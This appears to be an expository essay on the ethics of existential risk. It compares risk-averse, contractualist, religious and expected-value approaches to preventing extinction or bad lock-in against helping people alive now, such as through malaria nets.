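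The central claim of *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) is that benevolence is fundamentally a desire for the world to be better, and that wanting to make a difference can conflict with it. Someone who wants to make a difference and is risk-averse can violate *stochastic dominance* by preferring one option when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

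Suppose that, if you do nothing, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If you act, it will be worth 1 on heads and 11 on tails. Acting stochastically dominates doing nothing, because it replaces an even chance of 0 or 10 with an even chance of 1 or 11. But the difference you make is either a loss of 9 or a gain of 11, which is worth −4 with r(p) = p², so you will do nothing if you are risk averse in this way about the difference you make.

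Greaves and colleagues also find that such preferences can be collectively self-defeating. Suppose two donors can each save 49 people for certain. One could instead save 100 people if a coin lands heads, and the other could save a different 100 if the same coin lands tails. Each donor values their own gamble only as much as saving 25 people for certain, so both choose the 49 and together they save 98. If both had gambled, they would have saved 100 for certain.

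Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, discusses a similar case in which one birdwatcher plans two trips. If she knows about both in advance, she will take both gambles, because she cares about her total across the two trips and the gambles cancel each other's risk. The donors go wrong because each judges a contribution in isolation.

### Background uncertainty

Anyone who cares about the total value of the world faces a lot of uncertainty unrelated to their own choices. For example, nobody knows how much life exists on other planets or how well it goes. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has argued that if this background uncertainty is large and independent of what we do, even risk-averse people should usually choose almost as if they were maximising expected value.

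With r(p) = p², the programme with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people together is worth 10 on its own. Now suppose the planner is also unsure how many other people will survive for unrelated reasons, and that this number follows a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of the background, in lives | Value of the programme |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 76 |
| 10,000 | 97 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100 |

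When the background is much more uncertain than the programme, the programme hardly affects how risky the total is. This is also why 1,000 independent chances were worth about 95, because for each person the fates of the other 999 are part of the background.

Background uncertainty can also reverse Pettigrew's ranking. We can keep his probabilities and utilities, with r(p) = p², and add a distant civilisation that might have a future as long and happy as humanity's best one, independently of what happens here. If the chance of that is more than about 1%, Buchak's rule favours preventing human extinction. The rule gives especially little weight to a tiny chance of a high total when nothing else could produce that total. The distant civilisation could also produce it, so a small increase in humanity's chance counts for more.

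But the background has to be independent of our future. If intelligent species everywhere tend towards tyranny for the same reasons, the distant civilisation partly shares our fate and reduces the risk by less. The argument also requires people to care about the total, including lives on distant planets. It doesn't apply to someone who is averse to making no difference, because the background is the same whatever they do and so cancels out when they calculate the difference they make.

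Tarsney's conclusion relies only on stochastic dominance, so it applies to a very wide range of attitudes to risk. But it fails when the case for an act depends on a tiny probability of an outcome that is enormous even compared with the background. People may then refuse the gamble without violating dominance. One donor's effect on extinction risk could easily be that small, while a programme that lowered the risk by a whole percentage point would be much harder to refuse on these grounds.

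## What claims do future people have when they stand or fall together?

The total view, catastrophe aversion and Pettigrew's use of Buchak's rule all combine everyone's well-being into a single value, so small benefits to many people can outweigh a large loss to one. *Contractualism* rules out combining well-being in this way. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People can object only on their own behalf, and they can't pool their objections.

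### Justifying an act to each person

In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room, getting very painful electric shocks. We could rescue him by switching off the equipment, but a huge audience would then miss part of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones, however many people are watching. Contractualists compare *complaints*, or claims, one pair at a time, and the strength of a complaint depends on how much better off its holder would be under another option. No viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's, and nobody suffers the viewers' combined annoyance.

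Philosophers who doubt aggregation disagree about whether the number of people affected ever matters. In 1977 John Taurek imagined a drug that could save either David, who needs the whole supply, or five people who need a fifth each. Each person's own death would be worse for them, but Taurek could find nobody for whom five deaths were worse than one. Weyma Lübbe would toss a coin, which gives all six people a 50% chance. Scanlon would save the five, because otherwise the extra people could complain that their presence had made no difference. On *partial aggregation*, weaker complaints can add up only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest complaint on the other side, so ten cases of quadriplegia can outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can.

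### Is anyone bound to lose?

When outcomes are uncertain, contractualists have to decide whether to compare complaints ex ante or ex post. Ex ante, a person's complaint is the difference an act makes to that person's own expected well-being. This depends only on the probabilities that person faces, so the complaint is the same whether or not others share their fate.

Ex post, the complaint belongs to whoever turns out to lose, and it counts for more when it is more likely that at least one person will lose. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.1% risk of death. The chance that at least one of them dies is 100% if exactly one will die, about 63% if the risks are independent, and 0.1% if they all share one fate. The expected number of deaths is one in all three cases.

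In an article in the *Intergenerational Justice Review* issue "Existential and unknown risks for future generations" (2022), Marina Moreno applies the same numbers to a rescue. One thousand people are on a ship that may sink, and another thousand have a dangerous disease. We can lower the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for everyone in one of the groups. Helping the passengers has a 0.1% chance of saving anybody, while helping the patients has a 63% chance. Moreno thinks we have a reason to help the patients, because we are much more likely to satisfy at least one person's claim.

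*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante approach, using mass vaccination as a central case. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that Frick breaks the programme down into separate gambles. If vaccinating one child is a good bet for that child, vaccinating the next gives nobody a new complaint.

The ex post approach can give strange results. Suppose a disease will leave a million children with a permanent limp, and a vaccine would prevent this but has a one in 100,000 chance of killing each child. All the children might reasonably prefer to be vaccinated. But if the risks are independent, about ten children will die, and someone who compares complaints ex post may have to ban the vaccine, because a death outweighs any number of limps. Now suppose instead there is a one in 100,000 chance that a manufacturing fault will make the vaccine kill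 all million children. Almost certainly nobody will die, so the same person could allow this vaccine. A shared fate therefore weakens complaints against imposing a risk as well as claims to protection from one.

Ex post comparison can also lead us to choose an option that gives everyone worse prospects. Suppose we can either give each of 1,000 people an independent 0.1% chance of rescue or give the same people a 0.2% chance of all being rescued together. Each of them would prefer the second option, but the first is far more likely to save somebody. Someone who chooses the first option for that reason violates the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem.

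The ex ante approach also has difficulties. Suppose exactly one of a million people will die, nobody knows who, and giving everyone a pill that causes nausea would prevent the death. If each person would rather run a one in a million risk than feel sick, nobody has an ex ante complaint against withholding the pill, although someone is certain to die without it. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism fits many intuitions about preventive medicine but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, recommends an amended ex post approach instead and rejects Frick's argument for giving identified people priority over unidentified people.

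### Weak claims from both perspectives

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) makes the most direct application to the far future. In its example, a philanthropist can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one in a million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment.

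| | Ten patients | 100 million citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Each gains an almost certain escape from death | Each person's risk falls by five in ten million |
| Ex post, if the citizens' risks were independent | Ten people almost certainly live | About 50 people almost certainly live |
| Ex post, with a shared fate | Ten people almost certainly live | Five in ten million chance that all 100 million live because of the research |

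Ex ante, each patient has a far stronger claim than any citizen. Ex post, the research would take priority if the citizens' risks were independent. But in this example the catastrophe kills either all the citizens or none, so there is no outcome in which exactly 50 die. Curran therefore discounts each citizen's complaint by 99.99995%, which favors the patients ex post as well.

Partial aggregation doesn't change this verdict. Curran tests whether a complaint is relevant by asking whether someone could permissibly avoid that burden instead of saving another person. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. He should cross to help, even though there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. So a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a nearly certain death, and 100 million tiny risks can't be added together to outweigh the ten patients' complaints.

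The same test gives a different result for larger risks. Harry might be allowed to stay where he is if crossing carried a 5% chance of death. If so, a programme that cut everyone's risk of death by five percentage points would create relevant claims, and billions of these would easily outweigh the claims of ten patients. Partial aggregation therefore counts against prioritising tiny reductions in risk, but not against every effort to prevent a catastrophe.

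One could defend the research by first judging whether the harms are relevant to each other, as one death clearly is to another, and only then discounting them for probability. Curran objects with the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on an island's only inhabitant. If we compared death with delay before discounting, the passengers' complaints would never count, however small the risk.

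Moreno reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively, starting from Taurek's stricter view. Leaving aside the probability of success, that view seems to favour the far future. Most people who will ever live may live then, so they probably include those we could benefit most and those who will be worst off. Moreno then considers probability. If we can either relieve one person's moderate pain for certain or give 100,000 people independent 1% chances of relief from intense pain, choosing the larger group will almost certainly relieve someone's intense pain. Preventing extinction and working on AI alignment offer no such assurance, because they affect all future populations together. Moreno therefore expects a non-aggregationist to focus on the near or medium term, though they could still favour a project to reduce extinction risk if it had a good enough chance of success.

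The argument doesn't require future generations to share a fate completely. It depends ex post on whether one act's benefits to them occur together. An act that might prevent extinction this century will help either every later generation that goes on to live or none of them. Later dangers can weaken the link between the generations' fates without making that act succeed for some of them and fail for others.

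### Is this credible when everyone could die?

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a case in which the argument about the AI research looks much less attractive. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city. A government can either remove the danger or save one patient, Donald, who will otherwise die. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but the argument implies that the government should save Donald. Curran admits that this is hard to accept.

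One reply is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. If a government protected 5,000 such cities from independent volcanoes, it would have about a 92% chance of saving at least one city. It could then justify the programme to Donald by pointing to people it expects to save. Curran objects that a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone still seems worth having, but strict non-aggregationists would give its beneficiaries weaker claims than Donald's. Curran also objects that a government could add a useless project to a successful programme and call the whole package justified.

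Curran doubts that the reply helps with extinction, because each project changes the probabilities so little that the programme would need an impractical number of them. A more basic limit is that there is only one humanity to save, whereas a country has many cities. If the risk of extinction this century is 10%, even a programme that eliminated it would have only a 10% chance of saving anyone from extinction this century. A strict ex post view would therefore still discount every person's claim by 90% and give priority to one patient with an almost certain cure.

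Curran's second reply compares the reasons why success is unlikely. Evacuation plans and strong buildings work if a disaster happens, so over a long enough period they will probably save someone. Curran thinks most attempts to protect the far future are unlikely to succeed because we have so little control over it, and waiting longer doesn't help. But some ways of preventing extinction resemble evacuation plans. A lasting system for deflecting asteroids might be very reliable but go unused for a long time.

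Removing a 10% risk to everyone alive would save about 800 million people in expectation, and neither reply makes it acceptable to save Donald instead. The fact that people's risks are independent seems a poor reason to treat that choice differently. Curran leaves open which commitment we should give up, and suggests there may be no consistent theory that lets us dismiss trivial complaints in cases like Jones's and still attend to catastrophic risks.

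### From contractualism to malaria nets

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, gives a more practical version of the argument. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets.

The argument has three steps. First, preventing a grave harm takes priority over preventing any number of trivial ones, as in Jones's case. Second, preventing a large chance of a harm likewise takes priority over preventing any number of small chances of an equal harm. If Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance, an ex ante contractualist would probably remove Amy's risk, even though removing the others' would save four times as many lives in expectation. Third, bed nets reduce some people's risk of death by more than work to prevent extinction usually reduces anyone's.

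The third step is less secure than the first two. At the earlier estimate of $5,000 per life saved, nets that cost $5 per child would lower each protected child's risk of death by about one in a thousand. Fischer and the collaborator mention a common assumption that efforts to prevent extinction might cut the risk by one in 10,000. For people alive today, that benefit is only ten times smaller, a far narrower gap than the one between a death and a headache. One donor's contribution to such an effort would reduce the risk by much less, but a donor to the nets usually doesn't know which children will receive them. If a donation that saves one life could have reached any of a million children, it lowers each child's risk by only one in a million.

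Nets have a clearer advantage ex post because they protect different children separately, so a large distribution will almost certainly save somebody. Work on extinction lacks this near-certainty.

Fischer and a collaborator concede that preventing an AI catastrophe would come first if such a catastrophe were likely enough to kill people alive today and donors could reduce the risk enough. They doubt that most people should believe both conditions hold. Their argument therefore gives little guidance to anyone who thinks the near-term danger is high and that money can do much to reduce it.

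### Can people who never exist complain?

Extinction would prevent people from ever living, but the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns denies that this wrongs them. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) quote and answer her argument in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. She holds that we wrong people only if we fail to take their interests into account. If we follow a principle that allows us not to create someone, that person never exists to bear any burden. In her view, people must exist before they can have interests, and existence is not itself one of those interests. She still thinks that causing extinction would be wrong, because it would harm people who already exist, for instance by killing them early.

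Beard and Kaczmarek reply with an idea from Derek Parfit's last paper. Being created can be *good for* a person without being *better for* them than never existing. When we decide whether to create someone who would have a happy life, only creating them would be good for them. On this view, the possible person can give us a reason to create them, even though nobody suffers if we don't.

Finneron-Burns worries that complaints from possible people would make almost every act wrong, since nearly everything we do prevents somebody from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that such claims could carry less weight than the claims of people who exist either way. They think a contractualist can accept such claims but doesn't have to.

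Accepting that possible people have such claims would not by itself give a strict non-aggregationist a reason to prevent extinction. Suppose a couple can have Ann, Ben or no child, and either child would have an equally good life. Whatever they choose, somebody misses out on a good life, so the strongest complaint is equally strong in all three cases. These complaints give the couple a reason to have a child only if the number of complaints matters, since two possible people miss out if the couple has no child and one misses out otherwise. Similarly, any future in which humanity survives leaves out people who could have lived in a different one, so the claims of possible people favour survival over extinction mainly if the number of complaints matters.

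The low probability that any particular person will exist weakens these claims further. Fischer and the collaborator assume 2 trillion sperm per man and 350,000 eggs per woman. Even if we knew who a child's parents would be, the chance of any particular combination would be about one in 7 × 10^17. So no particular possible person in the far future can gain much, ex ante, from anything we do.

### Extinction leaves few complainants, but lock-in may leave many

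Extinction and a bad lock-in differ more sharply under these arguments than under the total view, because after a lock-in there are still people who have to live under the result.

| Outcome | Who could complain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction that kills everyone | People alive at the time | Possible later people may have no claims |
| A painless end to births | People who wanted children or successors | Nobody dies early |
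| Lock-in with poor lives still worth living | Everyone who lives under it | They might not have existed otherwise |
| Lock-in with lives worse than nothing | Everyone who lives under it | No difficulty about existence |

The third row raises the non-identity problem. Suppose people today carelessly allow a permanent dictatorship to take over. Couples then meet and have children at different times than they would have in a free future, and after a few generations nobody alive would have existed in that future. Lives under the dictatorship are worth 20, while the lives of the people who would have existed in the free future would have been worth 80. The dictatorship's later subjects are no worse off than they would have been, so by the usual definition they have no complaint against the people who let it happen.

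Future people born under an oppressive regime would still have complaints against their rulers. Once these people are alive, their rulers could treat them better, and the non-identity problem doesn't excuse failing to do so. It affects only their complaints against the earlier generation that made the regime possible.

Curran avoids the problem by assuming that future people have the same kinds of claims as people alive today. Curran's chapter on future people's complaints also holds the size of the future population fixed, so the argument applies more directly to lock-in, where quality of life is at stake, than to extinction. The argument also implies that claims can be very weak even when real people hold them. If a donation changes the chance of lock-in by only one in a million, each person who would later live under it has a very weak claim to the donation, and because they all share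 the same outcome, the donation will almost certainly help nobody.

Another way to avoid the non-identity problem is to say that we owe justification to future people in general, whoever they turn out to be. Fischer and a collaborator reject this because most people don't care about justifying themselves to the far future, while contractualism is meant to explain why we care about morality. That is a weak reason, since many people don't much care about justifying themselves to strangers with malaria either. Rejecting the idea also has the unattractive result that nobody would have a serious ex ante complaint if we buried poison that was certain to injure somebody in 500 years, because each possible person would have at most a tiny chance of being the victim.

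Claims against the worst kinds of lock-in could be much stronger. Fischer and the collaborator compare two people. One could have their chance of 50 years of torture followed by death cut from 0.02% to 0.01%, and the other could have their chance of immediate death cut from 20% to 10%. They find it plausible that the first person has the stronger claim. In terms of expected well-being, this requires the torture to be more than 1,000 times as bad as the death. But they expect the probability of such fates to be very low, and think a contractualist might ignore the risk entirely once its probability is small enough. They suggest it would be hard to tell a child at risk of malaria that slightly reducing an already remote danger took priority.

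## What should take priority, and on whose values?

Contractualists may rank malaria nets above a small reduction in extinction risk, but most people aren't strict contractualists. Someone who cares most about art, justice or obedience to God can ask how extinction would affect what they value, without first deciding how to combine different people's claims.

### A reason that most values share

According to the common-cause argument, people who value art, friendship or nearly anything else have a reason to prevent extinction. Its premises are that the thing they value is good in itself and that the extinction of life would destroy all of it and prevent any more.

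The second premise, though, concerns the extinction of all life. If only humans died out, democracy would end, but wild nature might benefit.

Besides egoists, people who think life is bad on balance and people who only honour values in their own conduct, the argument doesn't apply to:

- people who are almost certain that nobody can change the chance of extinction
- people who think their duties to those close to them outweigh duties to any number of strangers
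- nihilists, who think nothing has moral value
- people who think that humanity does more harm than good
- people who worry more about a future full of suffering than about an empty one
- people who reject the use of probabilities or expected value in moral decisions
- people who think that, beyond a certain amount, more of a good thing has no moral significance

Some of these exemptions are narrower than they look. An ecologist who would welcome human extinction still has reason to oppose anything that would kill other species too, as mirror bacteria might. Someone who cares only about people alive today has reason to work against extinction if it is likely enough within those people's lifetimes.

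Someone can also have a reason to prevent extinction without having to put it first. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on art, a $1 million gift to the arts adds about a millionth of a year's art. If extinction would eliminate L years of art, spending the $1 million on preventing extinction does more good only if it lowers the risk by more than 1 in (L × 1 million). With a constant 20% risk per century, humanity can expect about 400 more years, so the money has to lower the risk by more than one in 400 million. If humanity can expect a million years, the threshold falls to one in a trillion. An art lover therefore has to settle the same questions about hazard rates and costs as a utilitarian, and can't settle them by appealing to shared values.

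### A Christian case

Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, argues for preventing extinction without relying on the idea that we should maximise anything. The argument starts from the ideas of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas and concerns extinction that people cause themselves and that leaves no intelligent successor.

Aquinas thinks that natural human inclinations reveal God's law, and one of them is the inclination to have children. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If it drove itself extinct, it would fail in that duty completely and forever. It would probably also be guilty of pride, because people would have overestimated their control over weapons or AI and taken a decision about life and death that belongs to God. Finally, Aquinas holds that humans are the only bodily creatures made in God's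 image. He would therefore consider a world of flourishing societies better in kind than a world with one contented lizard, while a utilitarian would consider it better only by degree.

On this view, a shared fate can matter in itself. Humanity's duty to continue is collective, so the survivors on a few islands could still fulfil it. If human weapons threatened the ten islands, a Thomist would seem to have a strong reason to prefer ten independent dangers to a single danger that could destroy every island, even though each islander's risk was the same either way.

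Riedener concludes that avoiding self-inflicted extinction is a strict negative duty, like the duty not to kill, so people can't make up for neglecting it by giving to the poor. Riedener doesn't think believers can rely on providence to prevent extinction, just as drivers who trust in God still have to check their brakes. Nor does Riedener accept the excuse that nobody intends extinction, because Aquinas also requires people to take due care.

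This conclusion seems too strong. Riedener accepts that how much care is due depends partly on what a technology is good for and how burdensome the precautions are, so people still have to weigh one good against another. A donor who plays no part in building dangerous technology would also be helping to stop others from breaking the duty, which looks more like charity. The argument applies most directly to the governments and companies that create the danger. Riedener leaves open whether humanity would fail in its purpose or fulfil it if AI replaced us.

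### What people alive today should pay for

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, they put the risk at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the total is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

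They propose a ten-year package for the United States that includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Step in the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| American lives saved in expectation | 181,500 |
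| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Share that goes to Americans alive today (about 80%) | $517 billion |

These assumptions are cautious. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a life is $11.8 million. With that figure, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

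The weakest part of the calculation is the reduction in risk, which they defend mainly by saying that 0.1 percentage points is a modest target. For Americans alive today, the package breaks even at a reduction of just under 0.08 points. The case for the pandemic measures relies less on guesswork. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

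The last row of the table counts only people already alive, so someone who thinks nothing is lost if later generations never exist can accept the argument as readily as a longtermist. But the argument doesn't show that prevention is the best use of a donor's money. A reduction of 0.1 points would save five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, and a reduction of 0.5 points would lower the cost to $16,000 each. Bed nets save a life for about $5,000. The best measures in the package may be much cheaper than the average, but a donor who counts only present lives could reasonably buy nets and still want the government to fund the package.

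Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments for no more than this kind of analysis supports. If losing future generations were an overwhelming moral loss, it could justify cutting pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in risk, and voters would not accept that.

They also expect extra spending to achieve much less once governments have funded the best measures. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point.

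Refuges are an exception, because they would save few people alive today but might allow humanity to recover. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade citizens that refuges are worth paying for, and they want governments to fund refuges once citizens are willing to pay. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government would be justified in spending $1.65 billion a year.

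This is a good argument about what democracies can accept, but it won't satisfy anyone who believes Bostrom's largest estimates of the future population. If those estimates are right, even a tiny further reduction in risk would be worth more than everything the government had already bought.

### Preventing extinction or improving the future

Under *Maxipok*, a rule of thumb proposed by Bostrom, someone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers a counterexample. Terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the change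 in expected value is

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4.

The first term is the gain from a better chance of survival, and the second is the loss from a worse future. Because maxipok omits the second term, it favours the world government.

The example works only if the loss of freedom lasts and the terrorist threat is temporary. If people regained their freedom after a tenth of the future had passed, the loss would be only 0.5, against a gain of 1. If terrorists would otherwise pose a 1% risk in every later century too, a government that permanently removed that risk would lengthen humanity's expected future so much that a 5% loss of quality would hardly matter.

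Maxipok would be a good rule if every likely future were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers three reasons to believe this:

- Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually converge on the best way to live. But a dictator could discover what was good and not care.
- There might be a limit to how good a future can be, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. But if there were no similar limit to how bad a future can be, even a tiny chance of vast suffering could make survival bad in expectation, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.
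- The best use of resources might be so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it would count. But different groups could divide up space and use their shares differently, so the future could still achieve any fraction of the best possible value.

MacAskill compares the two aims with a simple model in which the expected value of the future is S × F. S is the chance of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe, and F is the value of the future if we do, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. His illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 80% for S and 10% for F. Making survival certain would raise the expected value from 8% to 10% of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it from 8% to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

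| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from perfecting the future ÷ gain from ensuring survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

He adds that a world that barely avoids extinction is probably worse run than most, so the futures we save may be worse than average.

But nobody can buy a complete solution to either problem. If the same money could close 1% of the gap in survival but only 0.01% of the gap in quality, spending it on survival would do almost three times as much good, even using MacAskill's first set of figures. He considers this doubt about tractability the strongest objection, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

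His estimate of F is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous world would be 90% as good as the best feasible future should prefer to work on survival. With S still at 80%, ensuring survival would gain 18 points, while perfecting the future would gain only 8.

If values keep drifting, even a successful attempt to improve the future may soon lose its effect, whereas extinction can't be reversed. People also disagree about what counts as an improvement. If one donor pays to spread a religion and another pays to spread secularism, their efforts may cancel out, but both could work to prevent extinction.

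MacAskill proposes aiming for a state he calls *viatopia*, in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish and society can work out where to go next. He suggests, among other things, preventing a small group from taking power and giving advanced AI good values that allow for reflection. People who disagree about the ideal society could support much of this, although anyone sure which values are right would have less reason to keep other options open.

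### What it costs to reject longtermism

Many critics think longtermism is mistaken whatever the facts about the future are. To rule it out on moral grounds alone, they have to deny that a small chance of improving future lives could ever be better than a certain benefit to everyone alive now. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) sets the small chance at one in 1,000 or less and assumes that any act that improved the far future would change who was born.

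The difficulties arise even without risk. A critic might say that making future lives better at the expense of present people can't be an improvement if it changes who will exist, because nobody ends up better off. Wilkinson tests this claim in one proof with three histories, to which we can add names. An "okay" life is worth living, and a dash means the person never exists.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve | Fay |
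|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | great | okay | okay | – | – | – |
| History B | okay | – | – | great | great | – |
| History C | – | great | – | okay | – | okay |

Ann is the only person who lives in both A and B, and her life is better in A, so B can't be better than A. Dee is the only person in both B and C, and her life is better in B, so C can't be better than B. Ben is the only person in both C and A, and his life is better in C, so A can't be better than C. If we can always compare histories with the same number of people, A, B and C must be equally good.

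Now improve Cal's life in A from okay to great. This makes A better than it was, so it is now better than C. But Ben is still the only person in both and still has a better life in C, so the critic has to deny that A is better. To avoid the contradiction, the critic must reject one of three principles:

- If the same people exist in two histories, only their well-being matters, and raising someone's well-being while lowering nobody's is an improvement.
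- If one history is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- We can always compare histories with equal numbers of people.

The third may be the easiest to give up, since it isn't obvious how to compare histories with mostly different people in them. But a critic who calls such histories incomparable can't also say that helping the present generation is better.

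Risk makes prioritizing the future harder to accept. One future might guarantee everyone a great life, while a gamble would give the same people a one in 1,000 chance of fantastic lives and okay lives otherwise. If a fantastic life is good enough, the gamble gives each person higher expected well-being, and a Pareto condition then implies that the gamble is better. So if the guaranteed future is better than helping people today, the gamble is too.

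A critic can reject that Pareto condition, and may have reason to because the future people share a fate. Either all of them get fantastic lives or none do. Bommier and Zuber's catastrophe-averse planner applies the condition only when people's risks are independent, so it could turn down the gamble without breaking any of its own principles. Wilkinson's other results raise different problems for the critic, such as having to say that some tiny increases in risk are never worth taking, however much better everyone's life would be if things went well.

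Most of the results also apply to preventing extinction if we assume that, when one outcome is better than another, adding a person with an excellent life to the better one doesn't make it worse than the other. Wilkinson thinks accepting longtermism is more reasonable than accepting all these consequences of rejecting it.

But the results show only that *some* chance of improving the future would be worth taking, perhaps one where the possible lives are enormously better than any we know. They don't show that anyone has such a chance, so a critic can still object on empirical grounds, as Thorstad does with hazard rates. They also concern which prospects are better, so a contractualist can accept them and still deny that we must always choose the better one.

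### Ranking causes when theories disagree

Rethink Priorities' *The CURVE Sequence* compares work on existential risk with work on global health and animal welfare, using several alternatives to expected value. According to Rethink Priorities, the choice of method changes the ranking:

| Method | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Contractualism | The most reliable global health programmes |
| Risk aversion about outcomes | Preventing extinction, and helping insects and shrimps in case they can suffer |
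| Risk aversion about making a difference | Helping people who already exist |
| Aversion to uncertain probabilities | Projects whose chances of success are well understood |
| Expected value over the next few generations | Existential risk and animal welfare about equally, with existential risk probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health |

Pettigrew's argument that risk aversion can favour extinction applies only if a future worse than extinction is a serious possibility. Otherwise, it doesn't conflict with the second row.

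Using expected value alone doesn't settle the ranking either, because the series finds that reducing existential risk has astronomical value only under a few assumptions about the future. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on the results, Clatterbuck (2024) says that an intervention's expected value depends most on how long its effects last and how the future grows. People with different attitudes to risk would often favour different projects for reducing existential risk, but they would agree on some.

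In *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments*, Davis (2025) concludes that the philosophical evidence behind most rankings of causes is too weak to justify much confidence in them. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

Uncertainty about which cause is best is not, by itself, a reason to split donations. Someone who maximises expected value should give everything to whichever cause looks best, even if its lead is small and doubtful, until further donations there achieve less than they would elsewhere. A small donor will rarely reach that point, so they need another reason to split donations, such as wanting to be fairly sure of doing some good, or thinking that each plausible moral view should control a share of the budget.
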